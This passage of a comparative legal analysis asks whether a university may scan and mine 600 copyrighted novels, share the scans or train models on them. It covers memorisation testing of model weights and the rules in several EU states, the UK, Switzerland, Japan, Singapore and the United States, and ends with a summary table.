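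Publishing the weights is the riskiest step. Section 60d(4) does not cover release to the public. A model that contains no retrievable passages resembles a list of word counts, and the university may release it. If someone can extract a chapter from the model, the university has in effect put that chapter online, and everyone who downloads the weights makes another copy. The order against Suno tends to support this view. Filters that block long quotations in a chat window do not solve the problem, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

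The university could instead keep the weights on its own server and give accounts to named partners. It could also publish results calculated with the model, such as how the probability of certain phrases changes by decade. Using other people's models carries a risk too, because on the Munich court's reasoning, a university that stores a downloaded model on a German server copies whatever that model has memorised, wherever the developer trained it.

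Testing for memorisation is easier for the university than it was for GEMA, because the group knows exactly which books it trained the model on. It can give the model the beginning of a passage and compare the continuation with the book. It should do this first with random sampling switched off, so that the model always picks the most probable token, and then with it switched on. Famous openings and passages that reviewers often quote deserve special attention.

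The group can also measure the model's certainty directly. Perplexity is the inverse of the probability that the model gives, on average, to each actual next token (the average here is the geometric mean):

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th. If a passage of 50 tokens has a perplexity of 20, each correct token has a probability of about one in twenty, and the chance of generating the whole passage is 20⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10⁶⁵. At a perplexity of 1.02, the chance is about 37 per cent, and the passage is practically stored in the model. The group should compare these perplexities with those for novels by the same authors that it kept out of training. A large gap suggests memorisation, but low values on both may only mean that the prose is conventional.

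Tests that count only matches of 50 tokens or more would miss many protected fragments, since as few as eleven words can be protected under Infopaq. But a short match may be a common phrase that anyone could have written, so somebody has to read the borderline cases.

The group needs the scans to run the tests, and a university may keep them for this purpose more easily than a company may. If the tests find long passages, the group can remove the affected novels or their duplicates and train again. It should reserve computing time for this in its grant application. The Munich court refused OpenAI a six-month grace period because the company had known of the infringement for more than a year and, by its own estimate, could have trained a new model in six months. A clean result cannot prove that a model retains nothing, since a different prompt might still produce a passage. But a rightsholder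 has to prove memorisation first, and a university with dated test records can respond much better than one that ran no tests.

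## How other countries treat the same corpus

The German permissions apply only in Germany, so a partner in Ljubljana, London or Tokyo who receives the university group's 600 scanned novels needs a basis in local law for every copy. A company faces the same limits but can choose where to scan and train. Both need to know who, if anyone, may scan the novels, whether a publisher can forbid it by notice or contract, who may receive the files, and whether anyone may train a commercial model on them.

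### Three other EU member states

Every member state had to adopt Articles 3 and 4 of the DSM Directive, so the basic permissions to copy are the same across the EU. The countries differ mainly on sharing, which Article 3 does not cover. Nobre (2026) compared their laws for the campaign group COMMUNIA in *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* and counted 20 member states that let researchers share protected material. The other seven are Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, Greece, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden. Nobre worked from the legal texts, some of them machine-translated, and did not have national experts check the results. The count also includes permissions that differ greatly in value, as Slovenia and Italy show.

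Under articles 57a and 57b of **Slovenia's** *Copyright and Related Rights Act*, mining includes digitising analogue content where the analysis needs it. A Slovenian university can therefore point to an express permission to scan printed novels, although national wording cannot widen an EU concept in Slovenia or in Germany.

Article 57b also lets researchers share the "results" of mining and make them publicly available. The mining must stay within its purpose and comply with fair practice, and the sharing must neither conflict with normal use of the work nor unreasonably harm the author. In *Text and Data Mining in the Slovenian Legal System*, Bogataj Jančič and Purkart (2024) consider this a good basis for sharing datasets and building open language models. The text gives their reading some support, because a scan is arguably a result of mining if mining includes digitisation. But publishing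 a novel that is still on sale would conflict with its normal use. The provision therefore helps most with sharing word counts, annotations and models, and perhaps with giving the scans to a reviewer.

In other respects, the Slovenian research rule is narrower than the German one. Institutions may keep their copies only as long as they need them to verify results, so a new study would require new scans. But Slovenia voids contract terms against general mining as well as research mining. Bogataj Jančič and Purkart conclude that a publisher can reserve its rights by a declaration but not by a contract. In Germany, a contract term against general mining would bind a company.

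Italy allows researchers to communicate their findings to the public if they express them in new original works. An article with tables qualifies, but a folder of novels does not. Nobre nevertheless counts Italy among the 20 states that allow sharing.

Italy has gone further on AI with a law of September 2025 that added article 70-septies to its Copyright Act (English translation in COMMUNIA 2025). The article permits copying for mining by AI systems, including generative ones, within the limits of the two existing exceptions. An Italian court will therefore find it hard to hold that training falls outside mining, unless the Court of Justice interprets the directive that way. However, the article refers to works available online or in databases, so a company that scans printed books has to rely on the older general exception. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the same law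 makes unauthorised mining of online works with AI a criminal offence.

**The Netherlands** kept close to the directive. The government's 2020 bill, *Implementatiewet richtlijn auteursrecht in de digitale eengemaakte markt* (Rijksoverheid, 2020), lets research institutions copy works, store the copies securely and disregard contracts that forbid this, but its article 15n does not mention sharing. A Dutch university could still give the files to a few named colleagues, because they would not form a public, but it has no equivalent of section 60d(4) that would let it share them with a larger group.

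TNO, a publicly funded Dutch research organisation, is developing the language model GPT-NL with a government subsidy. It plans to offer the model to companies commercially and to university researchers free of charge. UKB (2026), the consortium of Dutch university libraries, concludes that the commercial part brings the development under Article 4, so publishers can opt out. The Hamburg courts treated LAION as a research organisation although companies used its dataset, but LAION gave the dataset away. A German university that plans to sell licences for a model trained on novels should expect the stricter Dutch view to apply.

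National rules on contracts and reservations also differ. Nobre found no express protection in Latvia or Spain against contracts that forbid research mining, although Article 7 of the directive requires such protection. For general mining, *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) contrasts Poland, where a reservation must be machine-readable and include metadata, with Slovakia, which prescribes no form. COMMUNIA earlier found that 11 of 26 member states required machine-readable reservations for online works. These differences hardly affect printed books, because even the strict countries have written their rules mostly for online works.

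### The United Kingdom and Switzerland

The United Kingdom adopted its mining exception in 2014 and left the EU without implementing the DSM Directive. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. It sets no limit on how much of a book they may copy. Publishers cannot opt out, and contract terms that restrict the copying are unenforceable. The user must acknowledge the source unless this is impractical. For 600 novels, acknowledging the source means keeping a list of titles.

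The British rule on sharing copies is much stricter than the German one. Anyone who transfers a copy made for analysis to another person without the copyright owner's authorisation infringes copyright, and the section makes no exception for project partners or peer reviewers. The wording does not require the person who makes the copy to be the one who analyses it, so a librarian may scan a novel for a professor with lawful access to analyse. But the ban on transfers makes it safer for the professor to work on the library's server than to take the files away.

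In Britain, a company needs a licence to copy the novels for a commercial model. In December 2024 the government proposed a general mining exception with an opt-out, similar to Article 4, and authors and musicians campaigned against it. In March 2026 the government published a report that parliament had required and said it no longer had a preferred option. Section 29A therefore remains the British rule for mining.

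In Getty Images v Stability AI, a case about an image generator, the High Court in London held in November 2025 that a model trained abroad is not an infringing copy if it does not store the works. The Munich court reached the opposite result for ChatGPT, but it had evidence that users could retrieve whole lyrics, so the two judgments are easier to reconcile than they first appear.

Switzerland has had a text and data mining exception since April 2020. Article 24d of its Copyright Act permits copying for scientific research if a technical process makes the copying necessary and the researcher has lawful access to the works. Researchers may keep the copies afterwards for archiving and backup. According to the government's explanatory notes, the exception covers commercial research, so a company's research department can use it. The Act gives publishers no right to opt out and no fee.

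But article 24d permits only copying, so it does not let the group make the novels available to a wider circle. The Act does not settle whether an e-book licence can exclude mining. It is also unclear how much of a company's work in training a writing tool counts as scientific research. Testing whether a new training method works on fiction probably qualifies. Routine training of the version for sale is harder to defend as research, even though the copying is the same.

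### Japan and Singapore

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows anyone to exploit a work "in any way" to the extent necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings that the work expresses. Its examples include data analysis. A university or a company may therefore scan the novels for analysis, even for commercial purposes, unless the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The article does not require lawful access, so the difficulty that Szkalej finds in European law does not arise in the same form.

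The Agency for Cultural Affairs explains the limits of Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act in its *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024). A developer falls outside the article if it also intends the model to reproduce the creative expression of the training works, for example by deliberately overfitting the model to them. A company that trained a model on one novelist's books so that it would repeat her passages would run this risk. Imitating her general style is not enough, because copyright does not protect style. The article also excludes uses that unreasonably harm the copyright owner, such as copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. An author's declared objection to AI training does not by itself make the use unreasonably harmful.

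The words "in any way" also cover passing copies on, so the Japanese group may give the corpus to others for analysis. It cannot publish readable novels on an open website, because it could not ensure that visitors only analysed them. The Act has no general rule on contracts that forbid such uses, and a publisher might still claim damages for breach of an e-book licence.

Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 lets anyone copy a work, and store the copy, for computational data analysis or to prepare the work for analysis. Section 243 defines this analysis to include using a work as an example to improve a computer program, which covers AI training. The user must have lawful access to the work and may not use the copy for anything else. Section 244 does not distinguish between commercial and non-commercial purposes, and section 187 voids any contract term that excludes or restricts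 the permission.

In Singapore, the user may supply the copies to others only to verify the results or for collaborative research or study relating to the analysis. Section 60d(4) in Germany is similar but requires a non-commercial purpose. A Singaporean university could share the 600 novels with a software company in a joint project, and the company could train a product on its own copies. The publisher would be paid for the books but not for the analysis.

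Wyber (2026), in *Choose Europe… or Are Research & Science Better Supported by Copyright Laws Elsewhere?*, a comparison for the library campaign group Knowledge Rights 21, says that the EU and Britain exclude commercial partners from mining. This is too broad for the EU, because a German university may bring in a company that does not control it. Wyber is right about sharing the corpus, which section 60d(4) allows only for non-commercial purposes.

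### Fair use in the United States

The United States has no statutory mining exception, as *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) explains in its comparison with the EU. Courts decide case by case whether a use is fair, weighing the four factors in Section 107 of the Copyright Act: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it gives the copy a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

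Book scanning produced the leading cases. From 2004, large research libraries let Google scan their collections, and several universities pooled the files in a digital library called HathiTrust. Readers could search the full text but saw only page numbers and match counts. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, sued. In 2014 the federal appeals court in New York held in Authors Guild v HathiTrust that the full-text search was fair use. The search required copying whole books, and the court found that it did not replace reading them.

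The same court decided Authors Guild v Google in 2015. Google had scanned more than 20 million books and showed users snippets of about an eighth of a page. It permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one page in ten, and the authors' researchers could not obtain more than 16 per cent of any book. The court held that the scanning and the snippets were fair use. It also allowed Google to give each library digital copies of the books that library had supplied.

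These judgments cover the university's 600 novels well as long as the group analyses them and publishes only findings. It remained doubtful whether they would also cover generative models. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2021) pointed out in *Copyright in Generative Deep Learning* that a search index uses a book to provide information about it, whereas a generative model may use the author's creative choices. Dornis and Stober make much the same distinction in their objection to the German exceptions.

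Two federal judges in California ruled on generative models within days of each other in June 2025. In one of the cases, Bartz v Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude had bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. It had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries and kept them for general use.

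Judge William Alsup assessed the copies separately and held that scanning the purchased books was fair use because Anthropic replaced each paper copy with a digital one and did not pass the files on. He also found the training fair, and compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more competing books. But he held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies, even if it later used some of them for training. The authors had not alleged that the model's answers reproduced their books, so the judgment does not decide a case like GEMA's.

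Judge Alsup allowed Anthropic to keep its scans of purchased books in a general library. A German company with the same 200 second-hand paperbacks could not do this under section 44b, because German law would treat the library as a parallel archive. An American university cannot simply rely on Alsup's reasoning about scanning, because Anthropic destroyed the paper books, whereas the university keeps its 250 novels and returns the 150 it has borrowed. It needs the HathiTrust argument that its scans have a different purpose from the books.

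The pirated copies led to a settlement of 1.5 billion dollars, or about 3,000 dollars for each of some 480,000 books. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. At that rate, taking the 600 novels from a pirate library would cost about 1.8 million dollars, far more than buying them second-hand. The settlement paid authors and publishers for the piracy, not the training. It covered only books on file with the US Copyright Office within certain deadlines, which probably excluded most novels published only in German.

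In the other case, Kadrey v Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but only because the thirteen authors had not presented adequate evidence of harm to their market. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing texts and reduce human writers' sales and income. Alsup had dismissed this kind of harm. Neither judgment binds other courts.

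In the first US appeal ruling on AI training, on 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against the AI company ROSS Intelligence. It held that ROSS had not made fair use of summaries of court decisions from the legal database Westlaw when it used them to train a competing legal search tool. The Rio Times reports that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI, so the ruling does not settle whether training a writing assistant on novels is fair use. It does show that a company faces the most legal risk when its product competes directly with the source.

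In the American book-scanning cases, the courts relied on the fact that the public could not read the scans. The rulings therefore do not go as far as Wyber, who writes that American researchers can share digitised material in machine learning projects "without fear". HathiTrust offers researchers protected computing environments for analysing the texts and publishes word counts for each page. An American group would be wise to do the same with the 600 novels. A notice in the imprint forbidding AI training cannot cancel fair use, but an e-book licence with the same ban may still bind the group as a contract.

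### Training abroad and selling in Europe

A company could scan books and train a model in Japan or the United States, then sell the model in Germany. The AI Act is meant to limit the advantage of doing so. According to recital 106, the duty to respect rightsholders' reservations against text and data mining applies to providers of every general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. But a recital cannot by itself create an obligation, and European copyright law does not ordinarily govern copies made outside the EU.

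The Munich court's judgment against Suno is the stronger constraint, since it applies to models trained abroad if they have memorised protected works. It does not stop a company from selling a model that has memorised none of the novels.

### What the economic studies count

Lobbyists on both sides cite large figures. In *The Battle for Data*, the economist Bartłomiej Biga (2026) estimates that a completely free mining exception could add 1.2 trillion euros to the EU's economic output by 2035. The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, published the estimate in September 2026, and Meta paid for the research. An opt-out system would preserve 942 billion of this output compared with a system requiring prior permission, and letting authors refuse would cost the remaining 258 billion.

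The estimate assumes that a licensing requirement would substantially slow AI development. The gap would shrink if companies could obtain licences through collecting societies at moderate cost. The study also excludes the effects of AI output, so it doesn't count the losses of novelists whose readers switch to machine-written books. Biga acknowledges the conflict of interests and writes that no system can maximise the benefits for both sides.

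A 2024 study by the consultancy PMP Strategy for CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, estimated that generative AI put 24 per cent of music creators' revenue and 21 per cent of audiovisual creators' revenue at risk by 2028, with a cumulative loss of 22 billion euros over five years. The study did not cover books. Like Biga's paper, it has a sponsor with a stake in the result, and its forecast depends on how readily listeners and viewers accept machine-made work.

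Subtracting one figure from the other cannot settle the dispute, because one measures total economic output and the other measures the income of particular professions. Both figures concern commercial AI, and neither measures the effect of a university analysing 600 novels that nobody outside the project can read.

*Ten Findings Policymakers Should Read Before Proposing Research Rights Reform* (Wyber, 2026) summarises the main finding of an independent report that the European Commission published in June 2026 as a trade-off, in which more ambitious reform benefits European research more but also disrupts established publishers more. The report estimates that publishers employ 57,000 full-time equivalents in scholarly publishing, while universities, funders, peer reviewers and institutional presses contribute about 66,600. This is a good argument for letting researchers reuse research articles,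 because the public has already paid much of their cost. The argument does not extend to novels, because universities do not pay novelists' salaries.

### Which design works better

A university can get permission to scan books for research in all of these countries, so they differ more in how they treat the files afterwards. Singapore's rule is best for the research group because it covers partners and reviewers, applies to any kind of researcher, and voids contracts that would take the permission away. Japan's rule is wider but leaves more to judgment, especially on when harm to the author becomes unreasonable.

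American fair use can adapt to new techniques without new legislation, but users learn late whether their use is lawful. The litigation over Google's scanning lasted from 2005 until 2016, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Google could wait that long, but a literature department with a three-year grant could not. American damages also make mistakes expensive. Under a statutory exception, such a department can find out whether its project is lawful before it buys a scanner.

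The choice is harder for authors. Biga and other defenders of broad exceptions argue that copyright still protects authors when a model's output copies their work. This answers the complaint about memorised passages, but not Chhabria's concern about new novels that copy nothing protected and still take readers away. If that is the main harm, authors can bargain only before training, and an exception without an opt-out removes that chance.

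The European opt-out preserves rightsholders' ability to negotiate payment for commercial training, but not equally for every author. It suits a publisher that prints a reservation in each new book and has enough titles to sell a licence. It does little for the heirs of a novelist whose last edition appeared in 1974 with no clear reservation. A statutory payment for commercial training would reach those heirs without negotiation, although someone would have to set the rate and decide how to divide the money.

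*Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026) examines whether Nordic collecting societies are selling AI licences for uses that the mining exceptions already permit. A university that buys such a licence for its scanned novels pays for mining it could have done for free. The risk is greatest where the scope of an exception is unclear, because a licence costs less than a lawsuit.

The EU's separate rules for universities and companies suit a corpus of novels well. Universities can mine the texts even if rightsholders object, while companies must respect an opt-out. The research exception does authors little harm as long as the texts aren't made public. The weakness is that the directive leaves sharing to the member states, so a Dutch partner can do less with the same files than a German one.

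### What the Commission's review may change

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71. It considered the present rules insufficient for licensing protected works to AI companies and asked for changes. According to ITIF's *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026), Parliament wanted clearer licensing rules and did not seek to abandon the mining exception. ITIF, an American technology think tank, supports that approach and opposes broad mandatory licensing of training data.

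The Commission is reviewing the DSM Directive and will examine the effects of the mining exceptions as part of that review. It is also working on a separate initiative on creators and AI. Wolters Kluwer's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* reports that the Commission plans new legislation under that initiative and does not currently expect the review to reopen the directive's text. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) gives early 2027 as the possible date for a proposal. Articles 3 and 4 are therefore more likely to be supplemented by new rules than repealed.

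The European Commission's consultation, announced in *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis* on 29 September 2026 and open until 3 November, asked about copyright in scientific research as well as AI. In its submission *Key Issues* (2026), Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences of that name, asks for a right to communicate mining datasets to the public so that others can reproduce the research. It also asks for a mandatory EU-wide research exception that covers partnerships with companies.

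The most useful change for the 600 novels would be a mandatory right to share them with partners and reviewers. Germany would then have to keep Section 60d(4), and the group could work with a Dutch university on the same terms. A right to publish the complete novels is much less likely to pass the three-step test while publishers still sell them.

In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission said that it was completing a study on the feasibility of a registry of reservations that would recognise works by their content. Such a registry could solve the problem of editions for printed books. A company that scanned a paperback from 1962 could compare the text with the registry and find a reservation that the publisher had declared for the work in 2024. The registry would help only if publishers registered their older titles.

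The European Commission is also considering measures to help rightsholders and AI developers conclude licences and to strengthen rightsholders' position when developers misuse their works in training. On 17 November 2026, Germany and ten other member states called on the Commission to propose legislation protecting copyright in the age of AI (Euronews, *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026). Their request could lead to payment or stricter conditions for commercial training, but it need not affect university research, which the consultation treated as a separate subject.

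### The same novels in nine countries

The table assumes that the novels are still in copyright and that the user obtained the books lawfully. For the EU countries, the last column follows the majority view that training counts as text and data mining.

| Country | May the novels be scanned? | By whom? | Can a publisher forbid it? | May the corpus be shared? | Commercial model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
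| Germany | Yes | Research bodies, heritage institutions and independent scholars; anyone under section 44b | Not for research; otherwise by reservation or contract | With research partners and reviewers, non-commercially | Yes, unless reserved |
| Slovenia | Yes, expressly | Research bodies and heritage institutions; anyone under the general rule | Not for research; otherwise by reservation | "Results" only, under four conditions | Yes, unless reserved |
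| Italy | Yes | Research bodies and heritage institutions; anyone under the general rule | Not for research; otherwise by reservation | Only findings expressed in new works | Yes, unless reserved |
| Netherlands | Yes | Research bodies and heritage institutions; anyone under the general rule | Not for research; otherwise by reservation | Not with a public | Yes, unless reserved |
| United Kingdom | Yes, for non-commercial research | Anyone with lawful access | No | Not without permission | Only with a licence |
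| Switzerland | Yes, for scientific research | Anyone, including companies | No opt-out; effect of contracts unsettled | Not with a public | Only as scientific research |
| Japan | Yes, if not for enjoyment of the work | Anyone | No opt-out; effect of contracts unsettled | For analysis, not for reading | Yes, unless it unreasonably harms the owner |
| Singapore | Yes | Anyone with lawful access | No | For verification and joint research | Yes |
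| United States | Usually, as fair use | Anyone, case by case | Not by notice; possibly by contract | Findings yes; full texts untested | Fair use in two 2025 rulings; still disputed |
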